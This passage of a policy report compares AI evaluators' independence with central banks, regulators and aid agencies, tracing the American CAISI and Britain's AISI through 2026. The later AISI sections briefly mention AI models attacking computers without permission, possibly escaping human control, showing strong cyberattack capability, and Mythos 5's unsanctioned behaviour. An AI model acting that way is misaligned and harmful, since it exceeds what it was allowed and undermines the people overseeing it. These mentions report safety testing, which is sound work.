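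Moving accountability to politicians into the top fifth lowered the chance of four stars to 11.6%, although Koop and Hanretty had expected it to improve the work too. The effect was not significant in every version of the analysis. The duties they counted were mostly routine, such as sending annual plans, budgets and reports to ministers or parliament. The result is a reason to avoid paperwork of this kind, but it doesn't show that a parliamentary committee should stop questioning an evaluator about its methods.

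The star ratings are an imperfect measure. Only about one in seven of the experts the publisher contacted replied. The publisher also gives credit for pursuing politically sensitive cases, such as those against former state monopolies, so a high rating partly reflects independence itself. It marks authorities down for settling too many cases informally when they could have clarified the law. This penalty is the closest any of these studies comes to measuring clear criteria, but the ratings don't report it separately.

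The sample also leaves out authorities inside ministries, such as the Antitrust Division of the US Justice Department. The study therefore compares separate bodies with more or less legal protection. Governments with an AI evaluator inside a department face a different choice, which is whether to move it out.

### When moving work into agencies made things worse

Since the 1980s, most countries have moved some public services out of ministries and into semi-autonomous agencies, hoping to improve performance. *Agencification and Public Sector Performance* (Overman and van Thiel, 2016) studied 20 countries and found that this had a negative effect on both the output and the efficiency of the public sector. The data describe whole countries, so they can't show whether a particular agency did worse than the ministry that used to do its work. Governments with struggling public services may also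 have been more likely to create agencies, which could explain part of the result.

A later study, *The role of agencification in achieving value-for-money in public spending*, reached a more favourable result using detailed administrative data from Germany, Spain and the United Kingdom for 2006 to 2016. Value for money improved by 2.8% on average, but the effects differed between countries and measures.

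Neither study is about protecting judgments from political pressure. Governments created many of these agencies to manage services more efficiently, and an agency can control its own hiring while a minister still decides what it says. The negative result still suggests that separation can have drawbacks. A small evaluation body that leaves its department has to arrange its own payroll, security and legal advice, and loses easy contact with colleagues who know about weapons or cyberattacks.

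A separate agency can also shield the government from blame. In *Autonomous Agencies, Happy Citizens?*, Overman (2017) studied tax and police services in 15 countries and found no sign that people trusted agencies' promises more. But where an agency collected taxes, dissatisfied people blamed the agency and were less unhappy with the government. Ministers might blame a separate AI evaluator after an accident, even if they had ignored its warnings.

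### From the statute to the result

All the studies of legal independence rely on a causal chain. As Hanretty and Koop describe it, the law has to produce independence in practice, which has to change decisions, which have to change outcomes. If each link has a correlation of 0.5, which would be strong by the standards of such research, and nothing else connects the law to the outcome, the correlation between law and outcome is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. A researcher would need about 500 public bodies to have an 80% chance of detecting it, and these studies covered between 15 and a few dozen countries. Finding no effect in a study of this size is therefore only weak evidence that there is none. Large effects found in small samples may also be exaggerated, because only unusually strong results reach statistical significance.

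Legal scores can also mislead in individual cases. Britain's telecommunications regulator scored below average on Edwards and Waverman's index, yet most experts considered it the most independent in the EU. Germany's cartel office rose to a five-star rating although its statute gives it less independence than most. Edwards and Waverman suspect that countries where governments are more used to interfering with regulators write stronger laws to compensate. If so, a simple comparison would make legal protection look less useful than it is. Voters' dislike of inflation would bias the central bank studies in the opposite direction, so no general rule exists for correcting the estimates.

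Jordana and Rosas studied banking regulators in 81 countries and found that the benefits of independence depended largely on the political context. A statute copied from one country might therefore do much less for an AI evaluator in another.

The sizes of these effects do not carry over to AI evaluators because, unlike central banks and competition authorities, they can't act on their own conclusions. Koop and Hanretty also point out that an industry can more easily capture a regulator that covers only its sector than a competition authority, which deals with the whole economy. An AI evaluator is closer to a single-sector regulator, so protecting it from ministers would address only part of the pressure on it.

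The direction of the effect is more likely to carry over to AI evaluation, at least where a parent department has something to gain. Government forecasters lean towards the answers their governments want, and state-owned telephone companies got better terms from less independent regulators. Both findings depend on outcomes that outsiders could measure, and AI evaluation mostly lacks these.

An evaluator could partly fix this by publishing predictions that others can check. AISI's prediction about its Zero Energy range was wrong, but one error isn't enough to show a bias. With several dozen predictions, researchers could test whether the errors lean in the direction the parent department would prefer, as Frankel did with budget forecasts.

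## Aid agencies and their evaluators before and after mergers with foreign ministries

Foreign aid is a closer test of institutional separation than central banking, because governments have repeatedly moved aid work into and out of foreign ministries, which have other aims. Foreign ministries want allies, influence and contracts for their countries' companies, and the countries that can offer these are often not the poorest. Britain set up a separate aid ministry in 1964, 1974 and 1997, and each time a later government merged it into the Foreign Office. New Zealand made its aid agency semi-autonomous in 2002 and took it back into the foreign ministry in 2009. Some of the lessons don't transfer to AI evaluators, because aid agencies fund and run projects and AI evaluators don't. But aid also has its own evaluators, which have been through the same reorganisations.

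### Britain's separate department

In the Pergau Dam affair, diplomacy overrode the purpose of aid. In 1991, when the aid administration was part of the Foreign Office, ministers approved £234 million for a hydroelectric dam in Malaysia, which had agreed to buy British arms. The official in charge of aid objected that the dam was a waste of money, and ministers overruled him. Public auditors exposed the case in 1993, and in 1994 the High Court ruled the aid unlawful because the law allowed aid only for promoting development and the project was economically unsound. The legal limit on aid therefore had some force even inside a merged ministry, but only after auditors had made the facts public.

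The Labour government elected in 1997 created the Department for International Development (DFID), with its own cabinet minister. The International Development Act 2002 clarified the purpose of DFID's spending. The minister could provide development assistance only if satisfied that it was likely to help reduce poverty, so winning a contract or pleasing an ally was no longer a sufficient reason to spend aid money. The Act made separate provisions for humanitarian relief and Britain's overseas territories.

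The Act settled which goal came first, but "likely to contribute" is a low bar that almost any school or road in a poor country would pass, and the minister decides whether a project has met it. The Act's effect was also limited because it didn't cover aid that other departments gave under different legal powers. International rules allow donors to count some of the costs of supporting refugees and asylum seekers at home as aid, and in 2022 Britain spent about 29% of its aid this way, mostly through the Home Office.

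DFID managed nearly £200 billion over 23 years and had the support of Labour, coalition and Conservative governments, but it also had high-profile failures, according to the Institute for Government's *Lessons from the rise and fall of the Department for International Development*. In *Setting the Compass for Eliminating World Poverty*, Dissanayake and Lowcock (2023) examine its first six years and credit clear objectives that the department kept to, political leadership, backing from the rest of government, a growing budget, capable staff and good use of evidence. They think DFID's contribution to people's lives was probably significant but can't be quantified. Lowcock was once the department's top civil servant, so he isn't a neutral judge. Even in this favourable account, separation was only one of several advantages that DFID had at the same time.

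DFID lost its political backing despite its successes, as Urban points out in *DfID's rise and fall provides lessons for government departments*. British prime ministers can abolish a department without asking Parliament, and in June 2020 Boris Johnson announced that DFID would merge with the Foreign Office. He complained that Britain gave as much aid to Zambia as to Ukraine, although Ukraine mattered more to European security. He wanted diplomacy to count for more in decisions about aid, which is what critics of the merger feared.

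### What the merger changed

The Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office (FCDO) opened in September 2020. The 2002 Act still set the legal purpose of aid, but the department responsible for aid now had several other purposes.

The National Audit Office's *Progress with the merger of the Foreign & Commonwealth Office (FCO)* (2024) put the direct cost at £24.7 million or more over three years. This is small compared with the £10.4 billion that the merged department (FCDO) spent in 2022–23, but it excludes working time lost to disruption and almost all of the cost of a new personnel and finance system, which the department said it would have needed anyway. The FCDO decided measuring the lost time would be too complicated. It also never systematically measured the merger's benefits, so the auditors could not conclude whether it was good value.

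The effect on morale seems to have been temporary. The civil service's annual survey measures staff engagement, meaning commitment to an organisation's goals and motivation to help achieve them. In 2019 the score was 72% at the Foreign Office and 69% at DFID. It fell to 61% in the merged department by 2022 and recovered to 66% in 2023, just above the civil service median. Staff turnover peaked at nearly 11% in 2021–22, below that year's civil service average of 13.6%.

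The loss of expertise was more serious. The number of specialist development advisers fell 14%, from 867 in 2019 to 747 in 2022. In January 2024 a quarter of programme-management posts for major aid programmes were vacant. Some embassies lost their senior development post, which the National Audit Office says weakened the FCDO's credibility and its accountability for aid. The department itself rated the risk to its development skills as "severe".

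In the survey, staff also said whether senior leaders had a clear vision for the organisation, a rough measure of how clear its mandate seemed to them. The share who agreed fell from 51% in late 2020 to 42% in 2022, then returned to 51%. In June 2023 the government's project reviewers found that the department still had no common vision. There is no comparable figure from before the merger, and the department had several foreign secretaries with different ideas about how it should work. Still, the case shows that a clear law about how to spend money isn't enough to make a department's purpose clear to its staff.

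The Independent Commission for Aid Impact (ICAI), which scrutinises British aid and reports to Parliament, found similar problems. Nearly two years after the merger, it judged the government's response to its reviews inadequate in four of seven areas, according to Civil Service World's *Watchdog flags UK aid failings following FCO and DfID merger*. Its concerns included poor record-keeping, a lack of transparency and "strategic drift". On 24 November 2026, ICAI was still asking the government to state publicly how it would judge the success of its new approach to working with poorer countries.

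The government has partly reversed the FCDO's original design. At first the department had no senior post dedicated to development, because the foreign secretary wanted fully integrated teams. It added a director general for development and humanitarian work in March 2022, a development minister in the cabinet that September, and a second top civil servant responsible for aid in July 2023. Development needed its own leaders to stay visible in a larger department, and an AI evaluator inside a ministry probably would too.

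### The case for a single ministry

Merging an aid agency with a foreign ministry is supposed to make foreign policy more coherent. An ambassador who controls the aid programme can support it in talks with the host government, and aid staff can warn diplomats about local problems. Separate departments may give a foreign government conflicting messages or send ministers conflicting advice.

The auditors found some examples of this working. During Uganda's 2022 Ebola outbreak, health, political and economic staff planned a joint response. They persuaded other donors to help and concentrated Britain's limited money on the worst-hit areas. Diplomats also encouraged their host countries to join COVAX, the international scheme for sharing Covid vaccines. In Indonesia, combining two teams that worked on low-carbon development made it easier to use expert analysis and diplomatic influence together.

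These examples come mostly from interviews with people inside the merged department, who had an interest in showing that it worked. Governments can evidently get some of the benefits of a merger without merging departments, since these two had begun cooperating well before the merger. A government programme launched in 2010 had been removing barriers between departments overseas, and in Kenya and Uganda the two departments already shared offices, plans and some teams. In Yemen, where they had also worked closely, some staff said that the merger made no difference.

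The political scientist Shannon Carcelli offers a different argument for merging. She studied a 2001 agreement among OECD countries to reduce "tied" aid, which recipients have to spend on the donor country's products. She argues that spreading aid among several bureaucracies can weaken compliance, because some officials are shielded from the pressure to comply. She is partly concerned with departments whose main business isn't development. On this view, insulation protects an agency's existing goals even when they are bad.

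Coherence is also less useful to an evaluator than to an aid agency. One benefit the auditors listed is that officials can now give ministers consolidated advice without conflicts between departments. That saves time in an emergency, but it makes it easier for officials to soften an evaluator's findings out of sight.

### Telling the merger from the cuts

The merger happened during a pandemic and just as the government was cutting aid from 0.7% to 0.5% of national income. Spending in 2022–23 was 23% below the two former departments' combined total in 2019–20. The National Audit Office concluded that it was impossible to separate the merger's effect on staff from the effects of the cuts and successive crises. Its country case studies show the scale of the problem:

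| Country | DFID programme spending, 2019–20 | FCDO programme spending, 2022–23 | Change | Cooperation before the merger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | £96 million | £36 million | −63% | Shared offices, plans and some teams |
| Uganda | £125 million | £30 million | −76% | Shared offices, plans and some teams |
| Yemen | £238 million | £83 million | −65% | Shared offices and plans |

Budget cuts could easily explain a poor result in any of these countries. Some staff thought Britain's influence on development had declined, but they blamed smaller budgets more than the merger. Even the loss of advisers is ambiguous, because their number fell proportionally less than total spending. The merged department therefore had more advisers per pound spent than its predecessors had.

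A better test, which nobody seems to have run, would compare embassies that had similar cuts but where the two departments had cooperated to different degrees before 2020. If the merger itself mattered, results should have changed most where the departments had worked apart.

The merger may also have made the cuts easier, since aid no longer had its own department to defend its budget, but the timing only partly supports this. The government began a cut of £2.9 billion in July 2020, before DFID had closed. The next big reduction, to 0.3% of national income, came in 2025 under a different party, which wanted the money for defence. ICAI's *UK aid spending set to fall by around 42%* estimates the total fall between 2023 and 2027–28 at £6.5 billion. By 2025 development again had a minister who attended cabinet, Anneliese Dodds, but her resignation in protest did not stop the reduction. It seems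 likelier that both the merger and the cuts reflected aid's low political priority.

### Australia, Canada and the United States

Australia merged its aid agency, AusAID, into its foreign ministry in late 2013, and the stated purpose of aid changed soon afterwards. The previous government had defined the fundamental purpose of aid as helping people overcome poverty, and held that this also served the national interest. The 2014 policy put the national interest first and made reducing poverty a way of promoting it. The new wording was no vaguer than the old, so a competing objective can change which goal comes first without making the mandate less clear.

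Many specialists left after the merger. In a 2019 review, the former AusAID official Richard Moore estimated that the ministry lost about 1,000 years of combined experience soon afterward and as much again later. But the new government also made the largest cuts in the history of Australian aid, and Moore's estimate doesn't separate the effect of the merger from the effect of those cuts.

Canada announced the merger of its aid agency with its foreign and trade ministry in March 2013. As in Britain, a law on the purpose of aid remained in force after the merger. Since 2008 it has required ministers to be satisfied that official aid contributes to poverty reduction, takes account of the views of the poor and is consistent with human rights standards. Commercial interests already had a role in Canadian aid before the merger, and in 2011 the separate agency funded projects alongside Canadian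 mining companies. In 2017 a new government gave the merged ministry an aid policy centred on poverty and the rights of women and girls. Canada's aid priorities appear to have depended at least as much on the politicians in charge as on whether the agency was separate.

British officials asked other countries for advice before their own merger and heard that a shared culture takes years to build and that expertise may be lost. According to the National Audit Office, the FCDO still had some of the same problems as Australia, Canada and New Zealand.

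The US closed its Agency for International Development (USAID) much more abruptly. USAID was a separate agency in law but answered to the secretary of state. In January 2025 President Trump froze foreign aid, and in March the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said the government was cancelling 83% of USAID's programmes. The State Department took over what remained on 1 July. Congress had not voted to abolish USAID, but the agency's legal status gave it little protection from a president determined to close it.

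In the best-known estimate of the damage, published in *The Lancet* in 2025, Cavalcanti and colleagues used a statistical model to project that the cuts could cause more than 14 million additional deaths by 2030. The projection concerns the loss of funding. It provides almost no evidence on whether the State Department manages aid worse than USAID did, because the government changed the manager and removed most of the programmes at the same time.

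### Political control and the work itself

Mergers are rare and messy, so two studies compared agencies with different degrees of political control. Many American agencies give aid, and the president controls some of them more tightly than others. *The Limits of Foreign Aid Diplomacy* (Arel-Bundock, Atkinson and Potter, 2015) examined whether each agency's money went where need was greatest or where it served the president's foreign policy. Aid from the less tightly controlled agencies followed need more closely, while aid from the others followed foreign policy.

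All these agencies worked for the same country, so national differences can't explain the result. But they did different jobs, and Congress may have given more insulation to agencies whose work was already about need. If so, the difference between the agencies existed before the insulation. The finding still fits the argument for separation well, because it concerns how agencies choose where to work, much as an AI evaluator would choose which models and risks to test.

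Honig (2018), in *When Reporting Undermines Performance*, looked at whether projects succeeded. His data cover more than 9,000 projects that nine aid agencies ran in 140 countries. He scored each agency's autonomy from 0 to 1, using surveys of how donors behave. An agency scored higher if its funding was predictable, for example, and if it was willing to work through the recipient government's own systems. He measured how unpredictable each country was with an index of state fragility. His model has this form:

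project success = agency effect + β₁ × unpredictability + β₂ × (unpredictability × autonomy) + other factors

The agency effect controls for any constant tendency of an agency to rate its own projects generously. Honig found that projects do worse in unpredictable countries (a negative β₁) and that autonomy reduces this loss (a positive β₂). Moving from a fairly stable country such as Armenia to a fragile one such as Nigeria lowered the expected rating by more than half a point on a six-point scale for the least autonomous agency, and by about 0.06 points for the most autonomous.

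Honig's explanation is that insecure agencies need numbers to show politicians. Their managers set targets that staff can count, which discourages staff from using local knowledge or changing a plan that isn't working. He illustrates this with two projects to improve local government in South Africa. USAID mainly ran training sessions and counted attendees. DFID placed advisers in town halls for two or three years and let them set many of their own goals. People involved in the projects told Honig that the USAID training achieved little but that DFID's advisers changed how some municipalities worked. DFID had the second-highest autonomy score of 33 donors (0.80), and USAID ranked 30th (0.36).

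The study's statistical analysis covered nine agencies but not USAID, so the comparison with DFID depends on case studies and interviews. Because the model includes agency effects, it can't show whether autonomous agencies perform better overall, only that their performance drops less in difficult places. In predictable countries, tight control may well be better. Most of the ratings came from the agencies themselves, though the result held when Honig controlled for who did the evaluation.

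Honig's measure of autonomy also differs from separation from a foreign ministry. Much of the pressure on USAID came from Congress, which by one estimate had earmarked almost three-quarters of the agency's budget. An AI evaluator that left its ministry and answered to a legislature could face similar demands for countable results, even though frontier AI is highly unpredictable.

This need not contradict the American research on goal ambiguity, in which agencies with vague measures of success performed worse, because an agency can have a clear purpose without fixed numerical targets. DFID's advisers knew their job was to make municipalities work better and could decide for themselves how to do it.

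### Who evaluates the aid

Aid evaluators are the closest parallel in this field to an AI evaluator, because they judge other people's work but can't stop it. The World Bank, which lends to developing countries, has one of the oldest, the Independent Evaluation Group. Project staff first rate their own finished project. The group then checks the rating and selects some projects for a fuller review, which usually includes a visit. *What influences World Bank project evaluations?* (Kilby and Michaelowa, 2016) describes how the bank protects the group. Since 1975, the group's head has reported to the board of directors, which represents member governments, instead of the bank's president. Only the board can remove the head, who can't return to the bank's lending side afterwards. Lending staff and borrowing governments can comment on draft reports but can't edit them.

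To see whether these protections worked, Kilby and Michaelowa tested whether powerful countries' interests influenced the group's ratings. They looked at aid to the borrower from the United States and other rich countries, the borrower's voting record at the United Nations, and its seats on important committees. Only a temporary seat on the UN Security Council made a difference to ratings. Earlier research had found political influence on the bank's lending decisions, so this is a fairly good result for the evaluators.

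Other things being equal, the rate of selection for fuller review was 48% higher for projects that staff had rated satisfactory, and about twice as high for those with a poor-quality completion report. These choices are defensible, since a reviewer may want to learn from success or correct a flattering report. But the rate was 15% lower for projects whose reports arrived in June, when the bank's financial year ends and reports pile up. It was also higher for projects in countries that attract many tourists, where the reviewers would have to travel. According to the study, this selection did not distort estimates of performance. Still, legal protection from outside pressure evidently doesn't stop staff from choosing projects for their own convenience. An AI evaluator could guard against this by publishing its rule for choosing models and picking a few at random.

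An evaluator's parent organisation can also want good ratings for commercial reasons. *Strategic Evaluations* (Qian, Vreeland and Zhao, 2025) examines how the World Bank responded when China founded a rival development bank, and points out that a favourable evaluation is a subtle way to please a country that might take its business elsewhere.

Australia's aid evaluator had weaker protection than the World Bank's. The Office of Development Effectiveness opened inside AusAID in 2006, and from 2012 a committee with outside members oversaw its work. The office survived AusAID's 2013 merger into the foreign ministry and kept publishing evaluations there. In September 2020 the ministry closed both the office and the committee as part of an internal restructuring. It did not need Parliament's agreement because no law required either to exist.

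US law provides for an inspector general at USAID, but this did not stop the White House from dismissing Paul Martin from the post on 11 February 2025. The day before, his office had warned that the aid freeze and staff cuts had made it hard to monitor $8.2 billion of unspent humanitarian aid.

Britain's ICAI, set up in 2011, has fared better so far. A 2015 act requires the government to arrange independent evaluation of aid, but it does not name ICAI or set its budget, which comes from the FCDO, the main department ICAI examines. Devex's *Ministerial rhetoric sparks fears over UK aid watchdog* reported that many people in the aid world feared ICAI would close after ministers made blunt remarks about it early in 2026, although the development minister, Jenny Chapman, wrote that there was no formal plan to close it. On 19 March the government confirmed that ICAI would continue to meet the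 act's requirement for independent evaluation, according to ICAI's *Government confirms continuing role for aid watchdog* (2026).

The government then cut ICAI's budget by 40%. Beyond The Vote's *Correspondence to the Foreign Secretary and the Duchy of Lancaster* (2026) quotes a letter in which Sarah Champion, chair of the Commons development committee, said the cut would probably reduce staff costs by nearly half in real terms. She warned that waste and misuse of funds would be more likely to go undetected. Beyond The Vote's *Correspondence from the Minister of State for International Development & Africa* (2026) records that Chapman had defended the cut as proportionate because aid itself was falling from 0.5% to 0.3% of national income. ICAI's programme budget is now £5.04 million over three years, or £1.68 million a year. That is about 2 pence for every £100 of aid, based on ICAI's forecast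 of aid spending.

The cost of a review depends more on a programme's complexity than on its size, which weakens the assumption behind Chapman's argument that scrutiny costs less when there is less aid to spend. British aid is becoming more complicated as it shifts from grants to loans, investments and partnerships. The work plan that ICAI (2026) published in June includes reviews of Britain's £7.3 billion development finance institution and of how the government measures impact.

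The Center for Global Development, a think tank, has suggested that ICAI stop evaluating individual projects, which the FCDO can do itself, and instead check the quality of the FCDO's own evaluations. It also suggested letting ICAI examine any government policy that affects poor countries, whichever department runs it. Checking other people's evaluations would suit a small budget, and an AI evaluator could check developers' own safety tests in the same way. But this approach works only if the original evaluations contain enough detail to check, and ICAI has already criticised the merged department's record-keeping.

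## The American and British evaluators from 2023 to 2026

The British and American AI evaluators started out very similar, which makes them easier to compare than most aid agencies. Their governments announced them within days of each other in November 2023. Each sat in a department that also promoted industry, had no statutory basis, and relied on companies for access to their models. Three years later, Britain's AISI publishes detailed tests of the newest American models, while the American evaluator has reportedly had to stop publishing its assessments. Formal independence can't explain the difference, because both bodies would score close to zero on Gilardi's index. The explanation must be how each government treated its evaluator in practice, or factors that have little to do with independence, such as money.

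### A new mission for the American institute

The Biden administration placed the US AI Safety Institute in NIST, which is part of the Commerce Department. The Associated Press reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* that leading companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with the institute and follow its testing guidelines. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements that gave the institute access to major new models before and after their release. The institute and Britain's AISI then jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and published the results that November and December. At that time, an evaluator inside the Commerce Department could evidently publish findings about American companies' newest models.

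In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute CAISI. He complained that others had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and he told the centre to enhance American innovation as well as evaluate it. The announcement also told it to oppose burdensome foreign regulation and to compare American AI systems with those of adversaries.

The new mission's scope was clearer than the old one's because it focused staff on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. But the mission did not rank innovation against evaluation, which made its priorities more ambiguous.

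CAISI's report on the Chinese company DeepSeek, published in September 2025, shows how the change affected its criteria. Two months earlier, President Trump had asked the centre in his AI Action Plan to examine whether Chinese models followed the Communist Party's line. CAISI compared DeepSeek's models with American ones on capability, cost, security and how often they repeated the party's narratives. It ran these tests on both countries' models, so it did not hold domestic models to a looser standard. But politicians had chosen a criterion on which Chinese models were very likely to do worse. The competing objective influenced which questions the centre asked, though the questions were quite precise.

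### Two directors gone by July

In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became CAISI's director and lost the job within days. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, cites a Washington Post report that the White House had Burns removed after realising that he used to work for Anthropic. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, puts his tenure at four days and attributes his removal partly to the administration's antipathy towards the company.

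A government could have a good reason not to let a former employee of an AI company run the body that tests the company's models. Gilardi and Maggetti count such moves from industry as a sign of dependence on it. But Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, stayed on as the centre's head of AI safety. This suggests the White House objected to one company more than to ties with industry in general. The White House also overrode the department meant to be in charge of the centre.

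Chris Fall, an Energy Department official from Trump's first term, replaced Burns. Transformer reported that in May the Commerce Department deleted, without explanation, the section of its website describing CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Outsiders could no longer easily check the terms of the centre's access to these companies' models.

Fall resigned in July, after three months. This time a Commerce Department spokesperson confirmed the departure to MeriTalk. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, also became the centre's acting head, and it still had no permanent director in November. Hanretty and Koop treat rapid turnover at the top as a sign of political control. Burns's removal fits that interpretation, but Fall may have left for reasons of his own.

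### A small part in a large decision

On 12 June 2026 Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. RUSI notes that the order covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic responded by suspending access for all customers. Lutnick lifted the restrictions on 30 June. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes this as part of a pattern of reversals.

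Transformer found that CAISI was only marginally involved in the decision, even though its parent department issued the order and government evaluators exist to advise on whether to restrict a model because of its abilities. The centre seems to have tested a model days before Anthropic took it offline, and officials reportedly briefed Fall on the model's abilities. Fall also held technical meetings with Anthropic afterwards. But the outcome depended on a struggle for influence among the president's advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, pressed the Commerce Department to help Anthropic restore access. CAISI also had only a peripheral role when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

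Protecting the testers from interference would therefore not fix the weakness shown by the export controls. The testers may have reached their conclusions without pressure, but nobody had to consider those conclusions. Since CAISI published no findings on the two models, outsiders can't tell whether its evidence supported imposing the ban, lifting it or neither.

In June the administration also stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models, according to Transformer. In August members of Congress began asking why, and the government has given no public reason. The Associated Press wrote more broadly that the centre had stopped publishing its research, but NIST is now inviting comments on the centre's draft guide to measuring uplift. The halt therefore seems to apply to results about particular models and not to guidance on methods. Such results are more likely than guidance to embarrass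 companies and ministers.

Secrecy could be a legitimate reason for the halt, since a detailed report on a model that is good at hacking might help attackers. AISI had the same problem in April, when it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack. It published the results, and Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reports that the model completed 22 steps on average and the whole attack in three of ten attempts. The British government then wrote an open letter to businesses about the danger. Such scores can warn people without telling them how to carry out an attack, so secrecy might justify cutting parts of a report but is a weak reason to publish nothing.

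### From the Commerce Department towards the White House

In early October 2026 Trump told the federal government to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. This explains the centre's current name, CAISSI, in which "advancing innovation" comes before standards.

An agreement that Trump had just reached with the largest AI companies changed the centre's mandate in a more important way. The centre's list of tasks stayed the same, but the purpose of its tests became less clear. The companies promised several layers of checks on their models, including internal evaluations, audits by outside firms and reviews by their own boards. Trump called the standards "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing", but he did not say how the government would monitor compliance. Logan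 Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, asked the Associated Press what role the agreement left for government testing.

Anonymous officials disclosed a plan to transfer three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. The Information, a technology news site, reported the plan, and the Singapore broadcaster CNA carried a Reuters summary on 12 October. The three would report to Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A Commerce Department official said that Lutnick had invited both men six months earlier to help manage the centre. A White House official said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the government made its decisions because of poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

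In November two former officials gave the Associated Press a slightly different account. They said the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report to it informally. The White House did not answer specific questions about the request. Officially, CAISSI remains part of NIST, and the government has not confirmed that anyone has moved. Both reports describe closer ties between the centre and the White House, but they leave open whether the White House now gives the centre instructions or only hears from it earlier.

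Trump also put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal research institute, worries that treating model safety as a national security matter will give the president's officials more discretion and secrecy, and push aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. If Toh is right, the centre could gain influence within the government while the public learns even less about its work.

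### Britain replaces safety with security

AISI has been close to prime ministers from the beginning. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), it grew out of a 2023 Downing Street meeting between Rishi Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled that the pace of progress had surprised even the company heads. But until 2026 the institute was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and that department's minister was the first to change its remit.

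On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI). In *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology announced that AISI would concentrate on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office, and it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle said the institute's work would not change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start.

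Ruling out two subjects made the mandate clearer, in that staff and outsiders had less to argue about, but the ministry's other aims still caused some confusion. Kyle presented AISI as a way to raise public confidence in AI and encourage its use, so that the economy would grow. Honest testing may well raise confidence in the long run, but an institute with that aim has a problem when a model does badly. In the same announcement, the ministry published an agreement with Anthropic on using AI to improve public services and help the economy. AISI's testers did not have to win over the company themselves, because a separate unit had worked on the agreement, but their minister had to win over a company whose models they examined.

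The department's list of risks also left out the possibility that AI systems might escape human control. In a letter to Parliament, *Letter AI Security Institute*, Kyle acknowledged that danger might come from the models themselves and not only from people who misuse them. AISI has since followed this broader interpretation, for example by testing whether GPT-6 Astra would attack computers without permission. Its publications list also includes RealityTest, released in June 2026, which checks whether AI systems say they are AI when users ask, a subject only loosely connected to crime or national security. AISI's work has therefore matched its original mission, to minimise surprise, at least as well as the narrower one that Kyle announced.

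AISI was also to work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, which raised a different worry for the American research group AI Now. In *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*, the group saw this as a sign that the government was turning to advanced AI in defence and intelligence, where the models' own vulnerabilities could endanger national security. A partner that wants to use a technology can add to the competing objectives of the body that tests it. But such partnerships also supply knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks that AISI would struggle to find elsewhere.

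### The move to the Cabinet Office

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and almost immediately abolished the technology ministry. Its science work went to the business department, its digital services to the culture department, and AISI to the Cabinet Office. The government presented the reorganisation as a way to drive economic growth from the centre. It did not mention protecting AISI's judgments as a reason for moving AISI.

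In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, Dunlop, a researcher at the Institute for Government, called the abolition a mistake. The ministry had only just recovered from the disruption of its creation in 2023, and it could consider AI together with other technologies. Dunlop also doubted that a place at the centre of government guarantees influence, since the Government Digital Service had struggled to modernise public services while based in the Cabinet Office.

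The move put AISI under a parent with more than one purpose, because the Cabinet Office also wants civil servants to use products from the companies AISI tests. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, holds posts in both the Cabinet Office and the business department. Burnham gave Narayan a seat at the Cabinet table, which he said had "lifted the level of the conversation" about AI in government, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*.

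AISI seems to have been slower to answer Parliament than to answer the prime minister. In July the Commons business committee asked to meet the institute for its inquiry into AI and work. The committee's chair complained in a letter of 7 September, *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (Byrne, 2026), that AISI had taken almost two months to respond and had then suggested a date when MPs would be away. The reorganisation may have contributed to the delay. But no statute sets out AISI's duties to Parliament, so the committee had to rely on a letter of complaint.

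### How Britain lost and regained access to models

In June a minister told the House of Lords that AISI had been one of a few organisations with access to Mythos and Fable before their release (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The American order of 12 June then banned all foreign nationals from using the two models. As written, the ban covered AISI's British staff.

A second interruption followed in September, when Anthropic did not give AISI its Mythos 5.1 model before launch, although comparable American organisations had access. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* says, citing the Financial Times, that this was the first time a company had kept a major model from the institute before release. Kelly's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says that AISI had tested earlier Anthropic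 models before their release and had recently published findings about unsanctioned behaviour by Mythos 5. There is no evidence that Anthropic was retaliating, but when access is voluntary, outsiders always have to consider whether a company has punished a tester for an unwelcome report.

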